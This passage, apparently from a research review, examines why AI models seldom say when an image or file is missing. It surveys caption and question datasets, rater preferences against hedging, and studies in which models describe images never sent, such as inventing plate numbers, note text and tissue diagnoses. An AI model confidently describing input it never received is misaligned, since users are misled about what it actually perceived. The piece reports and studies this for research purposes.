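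The researchers found similar problems when they read samples themselves. Some people who wrote "I'm sure" in a question were admitting ignorance, as in "I'm sure it's a simple error". Of 100 posts containing "100%", 22 expressed uncertainty, typically with "I'm not 100% sure", and only three expressed complete certainty.

None of the phrases they counted in the Pile was a statement of inability. Where an admission appears also matters. On Stack Exchange, everybody who posts a question admits, by asking, that they lack some information, but people who lack the answer seldom post in the answer section. A collection could therefore contain millions of admissions of ignorance and hardly any in answers, the position an assistant's reply occupies. A count that pools questions and answers would not show this difference.

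Zhou and colleagues inferred imitation from word counts and GPT-3's behaviour. Later work tries to trace the influence of individual training examples. *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026) presents a method for finding the training examples that most affected a model's statement of its confidence. For OLMo2-13B, whose training data is public, these were often examples about confidence whose wording was unrelated to the question. The model may therefore have learned how people express confidence without learning when confidence is justified.

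### Missing negations in image captions

Kamath and colleagues provide the closest measured parallel to the hypothesis. They traced models' errors to an omission in the training text, then tried to correct the omission at its source. They studied four things that captions tend to leave out: spatial relations, the number of objects, the order of events, and negation. They did not count statements of inability, but negation is the most relevant of the four because "I can't see the photo" is a negation.

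The researchers first searched four collections of image-text data for text containing "not" or "n't". Keyword searches produce false hits. The search for spatial terms, for example, matched "under" in "jeans under $25". The researchers therefore drew 100 examples for each category in each collection and checked by hand how many used the word in the relevant sense and described something visible in the image. They multiplied that share by the keyword rate to estimate the true rate.

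| Collection | Main source of the text | Contains "not" or "n't" | Estimated true negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B | Image descriptions from web pages | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| COCO | Captions by paid annotators | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5 training data | Existing datasets and text generated by GPT-4 | 5.2% | 1.4% |
| Molmo training data | Annotators' descriptions and existing datasets | 6.0% | 3.2% |

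For comparison, the word "black" appears in 3.2% of LAION captions. The hand check made a large difference there because only about one in eight keyword hits was a genuine negation.

They then tested whether models trained on these collections understood negation. Each test item showed a photo and four captions of the form "a photo of a [object] that is not [attribute]". Three captions named an attribute the object had, so only the fourth was true. Random guessing would score 25%. The standard OpenCLIP models, which learn to match images to captions and were trained on LAION, scored between 11.5% and 13.2%. The models scored below chance because they ignored the word "not" and favoured the false captions, which named attributes visible in the photo.

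The two LLaVA-1.5 models scored 28.4% and 33.4%, and the two Molmo models scored 38.4% and 41.3%. The scores rose with the share of negation in the training data, but these models also differ from OpenCLIP in design, so the data may explain only part of the gap. Among models whose training data is secret, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 22.2% and its reasoning model o1 scored 64.7%. People scored close to 100%.

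Kamath and colleagues compared 32 OpenCLIP models that varied in size, number of captions (from 80 million to two billion) and length of training, and found that the error rate on negation stayed at about 87%. The trend implied that reaching human performance would take an impractical amount of computing, though the researchers acknowledge that such trends can break at much larger scales. Adding captions translated from other languages raised one model's score from 11.5% to 15.5%, which is still below chance.

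This is what we would expect if caption writers habitually use few negations, because two billion captions by people with that habit contain the same proportion of negations as 80 million. Even at 0.1%, LAION-2B contains about two million genuine negations, yet the models still ignored "not". Kamath and colleagues suggest that this is because a caption usually names the most prominent things in the picture first, and those are enough to match it to the right image, so training does little to make the model use the rest.

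#### Asking writers for what they leave out

The researchers next tested whether people would supply the missing information if asked. They gave annotators the same 100 COCO photos with one of four sets of instructions. The original COCO instructions produced 2 captions with a genuine negation, those for LLaVA-1.5 produced 3, and those for PixMo (part of Molmo's data) produced 12. New instructions with an explicit request for all four kinds of information produced 52 such captions.

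Requiring longer captions did not work as well as explicitly asking for the omitted information. When the researchers kept the COCO instructions but required at least 50 words, none of the 50 captions contained a negation. Annotators instead mentioned more objects and positions, which people already tend to include. Asking for one kind of omitted information also did not lead annotators to include another. The LLaVA-1.5 instructions, which asked for counts and positions, increased mentions of both but had almost no effect on negation. By analogy, annotators asked to mention blur might still not mention that half the image is missing.

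The evidence that such data improves a model is limited to counting. The researchers lacked the resources to build a full training set with the new instructions, so they fine-tuned a LLaVA-1.5 model on a smaller set of about 26,000 examples. Of these, 39% involved counting, the same share that their instructions had elicited from annotators. The model's counting score rose from 49.8% to 54.4%. An equally large set with only 6.9% counting data raised it to 50.7%. They did not run the equivalent test for negation.

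The parallel with statements of inability is also limited because a person who writes "the dog isn't wearing a collar" is looking at the dog. Caption writers nearly always have the picture in front of them, so they have little occasion to write "I can't see the picture". If such sentences are missing from LAION, we can infer little from that about how candid people are when a picture fails to load. Whatever the reason for their absence, a model trained on the captions gets no examples of a missing image paired with a sentence that reports it.

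### Transcripts, editions and medical scans

People in some professions must record what they could not perceive. Transcribers write "[inaudible]" where a recording is too faint, and archivists write "[illegible]" where the ink has run. The Text Encoding Initiative, whose standard for marking up digital texts is widely used, has a "gap" tag for passages an editor has left out, often because nobody could read them, and an "unclear" tag for doubtful readings. Scholars of ancient inscriptions follow the Leiden Conventions, agreed in 1931, and put square brackets around letters lost to damage and dots under letters they are unsure of. Radiologists note when a patient's movement has blurred a scan, and the standard reporting scale for mammograms reserves category 0 for examinations that need further images.

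Editors who transcribe documents almost always mark what they cannot read, which the hypothesis says other writers rarely do. But software may delete these marks before the text reaches a model. Suppose an editor transcribes a charter as "The king gave", a gap tag, and "to the monks". A gap tag normally contains no text, so a program that strips out tags leaves "The king gave to the monks", with no sign that anything is missing. An unclear tag encloses the editor's best guess. If the guess was "land", stripping the tag leaves "The king gave land to the monks", which no longer shows that the editor was unsure of the word.

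Marks typed as ordinary characters are more likely to survive. Removing tags leaves "[inaudible]" in the middle of a sentence intact, though other filters may delete it. The published rules for C4, a cleaned collection of web text from Google researchers, keep only lines that end in a full stop or similar punctuation, so "[inaudible]" on a line of its own would disappear. The rules also drop every line containing the word "Javascript", because many pages carried a warning to switch it on. Such a warning is often a notice that the page can't display properly, so it is also a kind of statement of inability, though software produces it. Without counts from before and after filtering, it is unclear how many marks these rules remove.

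The surviving marks may teach a model less than they seem to. From court transcripts without the recordings, a model can learn roughly how often "[inaudible]" appears, but not how it relates to sound quality. Radiology reports are more useful if developers pair them with the scans, because the blur is then visible in the image. Reports can teach a model to mention a poor image, but few can teach it to mention a missing one, because radiologists don't normally write reports about scans that never arrived.

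### Chatbot disclaimers and the closest direct count

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people have pasted chatbot replies, including disclaimers such as "As an AI, I can't view images", into forum posts, articles and datasets. Text collected after that date may therefore contain more statements of inability than earlier text, even if people are no more candid than before.

*Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) comes closest to a direct count. It investigates where language models' statements about themselves come from, and reports how often "I don't have access" appears in four bodies of training text. Two are pretraining collections, the Pile (used for the Pythia models) and Dolma (the main source for OLMo 2). The other two are post-training datasets, one of example dialogues and one of replies that trainers compare.

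| Training text | "I don't have access" per billion tokens |
|---|---|
| The Pile (pretraining) | 72.2 |
| Dolma (pretraining) | 99.8 |
| Example dialogues (fine-tuning) | 728.5 |
| Compared replies (preference training) | 1,488.6 |

In Dolma, the phrase appears about once in every 10 million tokens. It is seven times as frequent in the example dialogues and 15 times as frequent in the preference data. The scarcity claim is therefore correct for this one phrase, which is rare in pretraining text and much more common in text that developers selected or wrote for an assistant.

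But a low rate can still amount to many examples. Šekrst puts OLMo 2's pretraining at four trillion tokens and its fine-tuning dialogues at about 0.6 billion. If Dolma's rate held throughout pretraining, "I don't have access" would have appeared about 400,000 times in pretraining, compared with only about 440 times in fine-tuning. A model trained on that many examples has probably learned the phrase. If it seldom uses the phrase when a file is missing, that is more likely due to the contexts in which the phrase appeared in training than to a lack of examples.

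The phrase "I don't have access" could appear in contexts quite different from a failed upload. "I don't have access to the server" is a complaint about permissions, and "I don't have access to a car" has nothing to do with information. The search also misses "the picture won't load". The preference data pairs better replies with worse ones, so a high overall rate doesn't show whether trainers preferred the replies containing the phrase or rejected them.

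The two pretraining figures are weak evidence of how far chatbot disclaimers have spread. The phrase is 38% more frequent in Dolma, which contains some chatbot transcripts, than in the Pile, which predates their wide availability. But the two collections draw on different mixes of sources, which could account for the whole difference. Comparing copies of the same websites from successive years would give a more reliable estimate.

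Šekrst also provides some evidence of how such disclaimers affect a model, though it concerns claims about consciousness rather than missing inputs. Šekrst collected about 90,000 continuations from Pythia and OLMo 2 models at 66 pretraining checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) and three stages of post-training. The stock denial of consciousness was almost absent from the pretraining text but common in the example dialogues used for fine-tuning. Training on those dialogues made the models talk as an AI by default.

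This default depended heavily on the format of the prompt. Chat software adds hidden markers that show whose turn it is. When Šekrst left them out, the fine-tuned models mostly reverted to behaving like base models, and removing the markers had a larger effect than any rewording of the question. A fine-tuned model asked to write its own diary described an ordinary human day, which fits Pfau's idea that models write as if they had human abilities by default. If "I can't view images" works the same way, a model may produce it because the text looks like a chatbot conversation, whether or not an image is missing. The models had only 0.4 to 1.4 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), so larger ones may behave differently.

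Old disclaimers in training data could do harm. "I can't view images" was true of ChatGPT when it accepted only text. A later model that can process images may learn from pages containing this disclaimer that assistants can't, and then output the same disclaimer when given a clear photo. Adding human reports of broken links carries less of this risk because each report describes a single failure rather than a permanent limitation of the speaker.

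### How to count perceptual admissions

Counts of sentences such as "I can't see the image" in pretraining collections are hard to find, and Šekrst's phrase count is only a rough substitute. Researchers could produce such a count using methods like those described above.

Counting these statements first requires a list of phrases. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2023) offers a starting point, with 16 reference sentences for detecting uncertainty, such as "The answer is unknown" and "I'm not sure", chosen after a trial run with GPT-3 and related models. All 16 concern knowledge rather than seeing or reading. A list for perception would need sentences such as "the link is dead", "it's too blurry to read" and "you forgot the attachment", preferably taken from real threads about broken images. Scoring how similar each new sentence is to the references, as the 2023 study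 did, would help catch varied wordings.

Researchers would then check the hits by hand to separate writers' own admissions from fiction, quotations, software notices and pasted chatbot replies. Kamath and colleagues' samples of 100 are a reasonable model but give wide margins of error. If 12 hits out of 100 are genuine, the true share could plausibly be from 7% to 20%. Researchers would also have to read a random sample of other posts to find admissions that the search missed.

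The hardest part is finding occasions when somebody could not see or read something. An email archive that records attachments would supply some. Researchers could select messages that mention an attachment but don't have one, then read the replies. Suppose they find 2,000 such messages, of which 1,200 received a reply, and 1,080 of those replies mention the missing file. Recipients then reported the problem 54% of the time, but 90% of the replies mention it. A model trained on the archive would learn something closer to the 90% figure, which leaves out people who never replied.

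Forum threads are harder to study. When someone who posted a picture later writes "fixed the link", the earlier replies probably came from people who couldn't open it. Using only those threads would exaggerate how often people admit they can't see an image, because posters usually fix a link after somebody complains. Researchers could use archived copies of web pages to find other threads where the image had already stopped loading and nobody mentioned it.

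Researchers should count questions separately from replies, and text from before November 2022 separately from later text. Running the same search before and after data cleaning would show how many admissions the filters remove, including the marks left by transcribers and editors.

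## How dataset rules and human ratings remove admissions of inability

Filters like C4's can delete admissions that people have already written, and dataset builders can also keep annotators from writing them. Suppose a company collects 1,000 questions about photos, and 100 of the photos are too blurred to give an answer. If the company discards those 100, the model gets no examples of how to respond to a blurred photo. If it keeps them but tells annotators to guess, the model gets 100 examples of someone naming an object they can't make out. Neither dataset contains the answer "I can't tell", but the rate of admission among blurred photos is undefined in the first, which has no such photos, and zero in the second.

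### Captions and questions about photos

The COCO captions, which many vision-language models have learned from, mostly follow the first policy. *Microsoft COCO Captions* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2015) explains that the photos came from searching the photo-sharing site Flickr for pairs of common objects. Most were therefore presumably pictures that somebody had thought worth posting. Paid workers followed seven instructions, which required them to describe all the important parts of the scene in at least eight words, without opening with "There is". They also had to leave out unimportant details, past or future events, anything a person might say, and people's names. No instruction covers a photo that the worker cannot make out. The rules don't forbid saying so, but a short admission such as "I can't tell what this is" would fall below the eight-word minimum.

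The rules for *STAIR Captions* (2017), a set of 820,310 Japanese captions for the same photos, were stricter. Workers could describe only what the image showed, not their opinions, and the builders inspected samples and removed captions that broke the rules. "I can't read the sign" is partly about the viewer, so an inspector might have rejected it. Workers may have written very few such captions because the photos were so clear, but the number is unknown.

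The instructions for the VQA dataset, a large collection of questions and answers about images, discouraged admissions of inability in two ways. Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *VQA*, asked workers to stump an imaginary smart robot with a question that "any human can easily answer while looking at the scene". Ten other workers then answered each question. They were told to give a best guess if they didn't know the answer, such as the breed of a dog, and to try to answer even if the question made no sense. After each answer, they clicked "no", "maybe" or "yes" to show whether they thought it was correct. The dataset therefore records doubt in a separate field, which is left out when a model is trained on the answers alone.

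A few workers admitted ignorance despite the instructions. Among roughly 2.5 million answers about real photos, "unknown" appears 1,532 times, "don't know" 1,085 times and "not sure" 873 times. Together they make up 0.14% of answers. The scoring rule gave a model little reward for copying them, because an answer earned full marks only if at least three of the ten workers had typed it.

Agrawal and colleagues also paid people to produce something close to a mirage. Three more workers answered each question without seeing the image. The researchers told them that they couldn't know the correct answer and should give one that somebody else who couldn't see the image would find plausible. For real photos, their answers scored 40.8% for accuracy, compared with 83.3% for people who could see the photo. The researchers used these answers as wrong options in a multiple-choice test, so a model trained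 on that test would learn to reject them. But the exercise shows that a confident answer is weak evidence that anybody looked at the image. The paper's best model scored 57.8% with the photo, and a version that received only the question scored 50.4%. This gap of about seven points fits the earlier argument that training does little to make a model use the image when it can get the answer from the question.

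Davis (2021), in *Unanswerable Questions about Images and Texts*, argues that a system trained only on answerable questions will always give an answer. This was nearly true of many systems of the time, which chose from a fixed list of common answers. Today's language models can write any sentence, including admissions of inability learned from other text, so the argument supports only the weaker claim that they will tend to answer.

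Davis also sorts unanswerable questions by cause, using a photo of a picnic. A viewer may be unable to tell whether one woman is wearing lipstick because the detail is too fine. Another woman's feet are hidden, so the viewer can't tell whether she is barefoot, and hardly any photo could show what people are talking about. "I can't judge" suits a question that a sharper observer might answer, while the reply to "What color is the horse?" should point out that there is no horse. If the photo is bad, the reply should say so. A dataset that marked all of these questions "unanswerable" would teach a model to decline to answer, but not to explain what is missing.

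### A teacher that could not see the photos

Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, later used the COCO captions to create training data for LLaVA, an early open vision-language model. They gave a text-only version of GPT-4 the captions and the positions of objects in place of each photo, and had it write questions and answers in the voice of an assistant looking at the photo.

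The published prompt for conversations allows only questions with definite answers, either about something visible in the image or about something that can confidently be judged absent. It includes the instruction "Do not ask any question that cannot be answered confidently." Under this rule, GPT-4 could write a question about whether there was a dog and answer "no", but it could not write one about a sign too blurred to read. The rule was sensible, since GPT-4 had only the information in the captions and would probably have made up anything else. But it also meant that the conversations would rarely show an assistant saying it couldn't tell.

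The rule appears in the prompt for the 58,000 conversations, but the other 100,000 examples, which are detailed descriptions and reasoning questions, have their own prompts. One of the handwritten conversations that GPT-4 received as examples breaks the rule. Asked whether a skier is going cross-country or downhill, the assistant replies that it is "not possible to definitively determine" this from the photo, then says that cross-country is more likely. GPT-4 may have copied that pattern, and researchers could count how often it did because the dataset is public.

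GPT-4 could also admit that it had no image when its role allowed it. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues asked the text-only model what a rocking chair was made of, and it chose wood because rocking chairs are usually wooden. When they asked it to judge between that answer and LLaVA's, it began by saying that it had no image. This is a single example, but only the task changed, while the model, the question and the missing photo stayed the same.

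### Questions with guaranteed answers

Builders of reading-comprehension datasets made a similar choice with text. For the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (*SQuAD*), Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) had workers write questions about Wikipedia paragraphs and highlight the answers in the text, so all 107,785 questions came with an answer. Other workers who attempted the questions reserved for testing could leave an answer blank, and on 2.6% of these questions, at least one worker did.

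Builders of other datasets deleted unanswerable questions that had arisen naturally. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) describes how workers on the NewsQA dataset wrote questions after reading only a summary of an article. The full articles didn't answer 9.5% of the questions, and the builders left those out of the final dataset. The builders of TriviaQA, who searched for documents to go with trivia questions, also dropped documents that didn't contain the answer. These are clearer cases of filtering than COCO's instructions because the builders removed examples that already existed.

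The 2018 paper introduced SQuAD 2.0, which deliberately put unanswerable questions back. Workers wrote 53,775 new questions that seemed answerable from the paragraph but were not. One paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty without naming it, then mentions the Bald Eagle Protection Act. A careless reader asked to name the treaty will give the name of the act. A third of the training examples in SQuAD 2.0 had no answer, compared with none in version 1.1.

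The best system tested scored 66.3 out of 100 on the new version, while the same design had scored 85.8 on the old one. People scored 89.5, and a system that abstained every time would have scored 48.9. The researchers also made unanswerable questions automatically, by pairing questions with the wrong paragraph from the same article. The best system scored 83.0 on a mix of these and ordinary questions, but 67.6 on a comparable set that used the handwritten unanswerable questions. Spotting an obvious mismatch is evidently easier than checking whether a relevant passage contains the answer. The same may be true of images. If so, a model that learns to report blank photos could still describe a mole when given a photo of the wrong arm.

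SQuAD 2.0 adds no sentences in which a writer admits being unable to answer. The systems trained on it estimated the probability that a question had no answer and abstained when that probability exceeded a threshold. Such training can teach a model when to abstain without teaching it to say that it cannot answer.

People also often ask unanswerable questions when they really want to know something. *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (2020) examined 800 such questions, in six languages, from two datasets of information-seeking questions. Some were too vague, some rested on a false premise, and others had answers on web pages that the dataset builders had not retrieved.

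### Questions from people who could not see

VizWiz began as a phone app, released in 2011, for blind people, who could take a picture and record a spoken question about it but could not check the picture themselves. Gurari, Li and colleagues (2018), in *VizWiz Grand Challenge*, turned 31,173 of these questions into a dataset. They adapted VQA's procedure, in which ten workers answer each question, and added two options. Workers were told to write "Unsuitable Image" if the photo was too poor to answer from, such as one that was all black or too blurry, and "Unanswerable" if the photo didn't contain the answer. For 28.63% of the questions, at least half of the ten answers were one of these two.

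This share is hard to compare with VQA's 0.14% because it counts questions, while VQA's figure counts individual answers. VizWiz also has many more blurred and badly framed photos than VQA, and its workers were allowed to report them, so the effects of the photos and the instructions can't be separated. VizWiz does show that people readily report a bad photo when the instructions allow it. This agrees with the caption experiment described earlier, in which Kamath and colleagues got many more negations by asking for them.

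The original app may have produced even better evidence of what people say when they can't make out a photo and someone needs an answer. Users received replies from paid workers or an automated service, or through Facebook, Twitter or email, and some of the people replying presumably wrote things like "too dark, try again". But Gurari and colleagues wanted uniform data for training and testing, so they collected new answers and asked workers to keep each one to a brief phrase.

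They also tested three designs of question-answering system, each trained in three ways. The table gives the range of accuracy across the designs.

| Training data | Unanswerable questions | Yes/no questions | Other questions, excluding numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA 2.0 only | 6.0–7.1% | 58.2–60.5% | 14.2–15.5% |
| VQA 2.0, then VizWiz | 77.0–78.1% | 66.9–68.1% | 27.5–29.4% |
| VizWiz only | 80.2–80.5% | 59.6–60.8% | 26.4–27.4% |

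The systems trained on VQA 2.0 could choose only from that dataset's 3,000 most frequent answers, which explains the bluffing in the first column more simply than the missing examples do. Only 824 of the 3,000 most frequent VizWiz answers were on that list, and Gurari and colleagues attribute the poor results largely to this. If "unanswerable" was not on the list, a system could not have chosen it however well it detected the blur, whereas a chatbot is not limited to a fixed list of answers.

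A separate test had software rank questions by how likely they were to be unanswerable. A classifier trained on VizWiz reached an average precision of 64 out of 100 from the photo alone and 71.7 from the photo and question together. An existing method, trained on clear photos with irrelevant questions, scored only 30.6. That is little better than random ranking, which would score roughly the share of unanswerable questions, so training on irrelevant questions had hardly helped it detect bad photos.

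The VizWiz captioning task restricted how workers could report that they couldn't make something out. *Assessing Image Quality Issues for Real-World Problems* (2020) describes a button for unrecognisable photos that filled in the sentence "Quality issues are too severe to recognize the visual content." According to *Captioning Images Taken by People Who Are Blind* (2020), the quality checks singled out workers who used this sentence for more than half their photos, which was reasonable because the button was also a quick way to skip work. The checks also singled out workers who used words like "blurry" in captions they wrote themselves, so a caption such as "a can of soup with a label too blurry to read" could count against its writer. The resulting training data would contain many statements that a whole photo is unreadable, all in the same words, and few that only part of a photo is.

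VizWiz is small compared with the data large models learn from. In *Certainly Uncertain*, Chandu, Li and colleagues (2025) say that teaching a model to admit "I don't know" takes a large and varied dataset, and that most internet data is "not readily applicable" because it focuses on certain scenarios, such as text describing an image. They say this in passing and give no count to support it. They made their own data by erasing objects from photos so that questions about those objects had no answer, and by having GPT-4 write answerable and unanswerable questions from captions. About half of the resulting 178,000 questions call for an admission, and training on the dataset made models better at declining to answer. But a photo with an object erased is still clear, so most of this data concerns missing details rather than missing images.

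These rules and deletions show that builders filtered out unanswerable questions and, in VQA's case, admissions as well, but not that the filtering made later models overconfident. Early ChatGPT, which accepted only text, described invented films and websites as if they were real, and photo datasets probably can't explain that. In a fair test, researchers would give all annotators the same photos, some of them unreadable, with VQA's instructions for half the annotators and VizWiz's for the other half. They would then train two otherwise identical models, one on each set of answers.

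### What raters reward

Human ratings can teach an assistant to make fewer admissions of inability, even when its training examples contain many of them. In a common form of post-training, raters compare two replies and choose the better one. A second model, called the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the assistant then learns to write replies that the reward model scores highly. If raters mark down replies that express doubt, the assistant will learn to express less of it.

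In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) looked for such a preference in models they accessed between June and November 2023. They first gave a public reward model questions of the form "What is the capital of X?", with replies built on common phrases that weakened the claim ("I think it's"), strengthened it, or stated it plainly. They then counted the weakening and strengthening phrases in four comparison datasets that developers had used to train that model.

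| Wording | Average reward score | Share of preferred texts | Share of rejected texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 4.03 | not given | not given |
| Strengthened | 0.82 | 2.72% | 2.95% |
| Weakened | −1.86 | 4.47% | 5.02% |

Raters mildly preferred plain texts to those with weakening phrases. These phrases were about 12% more frequent in rejected texts than in preferred ones, and in direct comparisons raters chose texts with them 9% less often than plain texts. Raters didn't favour strengthened claims either. The reward model penalised weakening much more heavily, scoring plain replies 5.89 points above weakened ones. Under the logistic function usually used to convert reward score differences into probabilities, that gap means choosing the plain reply 99.7% of the time. Either training amplified a slight preference, or short replies about capital cities provoke an unusually strong one.

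The rating data also don't show why raters rejected hedged texts. In another part of the study, models answering multiple-choice questions were correct 53% of the time when they used a strengthening phrase and 32% when they used a weakening one. If the comparison datasets followed the same pattern, raters who cared only about accuracy would still have rejected more of the hedged texts. Marking down "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott" is reasonable when the writer could have known that Nouakchott is the capital of Mauritania. It does harm when the writer was guessing, because users treat a plain answer as a confident one. In a trial, 25 participants relied on plain answers nearly 90% of the time and chose to look up about 90% of the weakened ones.

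Zhou and colleagues also compared models at different stages of training. Base models from the GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 families used more weakening than strengthening phrases, and the versions trained on human ratings did the opposite. This suggests that the shift away from hedges came from the rewards rather than the text. But this stage of training rewards many qualities at once, so the comparison does not show that raters' dislike of hedges caused the shift. It is also weak evidence about statements of inability, because hedges are a poor guide to them.

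These results come from models several generations old, and they don't show whether today's raters have the same preference. Some developers now have written rules asking models to express more doubt. A behaviour specification reproduced in *SpecEval* (2025) tells assistants to express uncertainty when a question goes beyond their knowledge, reasoning or available information, especially if doing so would change what the user does. *Apertus* (2025), a report on an open language model, lists system prompts that invite the model to use words such as "perhaps" and to answer "I don't know" if necessary.

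The effect of such rules on a model's behaviour depends partly on whether raters and reward models follow them. Researchers could test raters by showing them a question about a photo with two replies, one describing the photo and the other reporting that no photo arrived. The photo would be attached in only half the cases. Raters who value accuracy should choose the report only when the photo is missing, while raters who dislike admissions of inability would choose the description every time.

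## What models say when an input is missing or unreadable

A finished model's behavior reflects its pretraining text, the rules used to build its datasets and the preferences of its raters. Researchers can measure the combined effect by asking the model about a photo without attaching one. They can't tell from this test which stage of training produced the reply, but they can narrow the possibilities by comparing models and prompts.

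### Questions about images nobody sent

Asadi and colleagues wrote 200 such questions, ten in each of 20 categories, including chest X-rays, skin lesions, birds, circuit diagrams and number plates. They sent each one as plain text, for example "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", with no other instructions. They used GPT-5 to check whether each reply mentioned a missing image or expressed any uncertainty, and counted replies that did neither as mirages. This test produced the average mirage rate of over 60% mentioned earlier. The models tested included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5.

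The judging rule can miss mirages and can also count responses that are not mirages. "This may be a hairline fracture" is not counted, although it is only a hedge. A model that declined to diagnose on safety grounds, without mentioning the image, would be counted as producing a mirage.

The published examples are clear-cut, though. Asked to transcribe a handwritten note, Gemini 3 Pro replied "Remember to check the expiration date of the milk before drinking it." It also gave a Texas number plate, BYR 3342, and said a crowd contained exactly 98 people. When asked to identify the tissue on a slide, GPT-5 reported kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported heart muscle, and each described microscopic details that fit the tissue it named.

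Some instructions made mirages more common. The researchers repeated the test with a prompt of a kind common in benchmark testing, which included the sentence "Base your statements on the visual evidence in the data." Most models then gave confident answers 90–100% of the time. The instruction seems to have worked as another sign that an image existed, rather than making the models check for one. Stating "Number of attachments: 1" also raised the rate. This fits the earlier argument about forums stripped of their pictures, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that models treat what users tell them as true.

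The same models reported missing images more often in the companies' chat apps than through the programming interfaces that developers use. Asadi and colleagues suspect that the apps have extra safeguards. The apps did no better when the prompt claimed that an image was attached, but people who simply forget to attach a photo in an app probably see fewer mirages than the headline figure suggests.

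The evidence that medical mirages lean towards alarming diagnoses also comes from prompts in which the researchers claimed to have attached an image. They asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis 200 times for each of five types of image, including brain scans and photos of moles. "Normal" and "no diagnosis" were among the most frequent results, but diseases together outnumbered them. Heart attacks and melanoma were among the common diagnoses.

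### Scoring well without the image

Asadi and colleagues also ran four models on six standard image and video benchmarks with the images removed. On average, the models kept 70–80% of the accuracy they had with images. This share ranged from 60% to 99% across individual benchmarks, with the medical ones at the upper end.

These percentages include lucky guesses. On MicroVQA, a set of 1,042 microscopy questions with five options each, GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% with the images and 43.8% without them, so it kept 71% of its accuracy. Random guessing would score 20%, about a third of the score with images. Counting only accuracy above chance, GPT-5.1 kept 57%. The prompts for most of these benchmarks also required the model to select an answer, so the scores measure how well it can answer from the text alone, but not whether it would have reported the missing image if it had been free not to choose.

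The researchers then discarded every question that any of three models had answered correctly without its image, which removed about three quarters of each of the three benchmarks they filtered. Much of that was luck, because three models guessing at random among five options would together eliminate 49% of the questions. On the remaining MicroVQA questions, GPT-5.1 scored only 15.4% with the images. A model that repeated the answers it gave without images would score zero on these questions, and one that guessed again at random would score 20%, so the images seem to have helped GPT-5.1 little.

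#### Why a missing image might beat a guess

The researchers asked GPT-5.1 the same questions again without images, but this time they told it that the images had been removed and asked for a best guess with a reason. On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of university-level questions in 30 academic subjects, its accuracy fell in 23 subjects, rose in five and stayed the same in two.

Asadi and colleagues suggest that the two prompts put the model into different modes. When told to guess, it reasons cautiously from clues it can identify in the question. When it behaves as though the image exists, it constructs a picture that fits the question, using patterns in the benchmark that it doesn't use when guessing deliberately. For example, exam questions usually show textbook cases, so a model that describes the textbook case will often choose the right option.

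If this is correct, GPT-5.1 can behave differently when told that an image is missing, but doesn't do so unprompted. It would also mean that training which rewards correct answers could strengthen the habit of inventing pictures, because doing so helps the model answer correctly. But the evidence comes from a single model, and the guessing prompt also added instructions to give a reason and rely on existing knowledge. A cleaner test would change the prompt only by stating that the image is missing.

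In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a small text-only model, Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays with every X-ray removed. Using wording alone, it beat all the leading vision-language models on test questions it had not trained on, and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. Its explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference ones, so a detailed account of an X-ray is poor evidence that a model used it.

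Han, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to See Before Seeing*, found that leaving images out of part of a model's training can raise its scores on tests that include images. They gave two models an extra early stage of training on questions about images, without the images, and then trained them on images as usual. Average scores across 16 vision benchmarks rose from 37.3 to 38.2 for one model and from 38.6 to 39.6 for the other. The gains were largest on questions that draw on general knowledge, while scores for reading text and charts fell. They advise against making this standard practice, because a model without an image should report that it is missing. They didn't measure whether the extra stage increased mirages, but a developer who looked only at benchmark scores could come to favour training that encourages mirages.

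### Why some models report a missing image and others don't

Later models vary widely in how often they report a missing input. In *Science Edge Evaluation*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,116 questions in chemistry, biology and materials science about images such as spectra, microscope images and photographs of gels. They put the questions to 28 models with the images and again without them. The models reported that the image was missing in 2,888 (9.2%) of the 31,248 replies they gave without images. The table shows seven of the models.

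| Model | Reported the missing image | Accuracy with images | Accuracy without images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 51.2% | 37.0% | 12.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 48.5% | 53.2% | 19.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 48.0% | 53.7% | 19.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15.0% | 48.7% | not given |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 8.8% | 44.2% | 24.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.0% | 30.6% | 20.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.8% | 54.9% | 31.4% |

The three models at the top of the table accounted for 57% of all the reports, and the median model's rate was only 3.7%. Skill with images made little difference to this rate. Gemini 4 Argon was the most accurate of the 28 models when it had the images, but it almost never reported that they were missing.

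These rates understate how often models detected that an image was missing. A reply counted only if it cited the missing image and withheld an answer. "The image is missing, but my best guess is B" would count as honest in Asadi and colleagues' test but as a failure in this one. The prompt also asked for an answer, and the scores without images show that some questions can be answered from their text alone, so even a perfect model might not report every missing image.

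Safety filters blocked some of Claude's replies. These stayed in the total but couldn't count as reports of a missing image, so Claude's figures may be too low. But even if filters had blocked half of Claude Opus 5.5's replies, its rate among the rest would be only about 6%.

The scoring counted every refusal as a wrong answer, so a model could score higher by guessing than by reporting that an image was missing. On the questions where they did not report a missing image, GPT-6 Astra was right about 38% of the time and Gemini 4 Argon about 32%. But Gemini 4 Argon reported missing images so rarely that its overall score was 11.5 points higher than GPT-6 Astra's 19.9%. Kalai and colleagues describe the same incentive for factual questions.

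#### What the spread implies about pretraining text

The rates run from zero for Claude Opus 5 to 51.2% for Grok 4.7. Differences in post-training are a more likely explanation for a gap of that size than the scarcity of admissions in public web text, since the leading developers probably train on much of the same text, although most keep the details secret. Private or machine-written pretraining data could also contribute.

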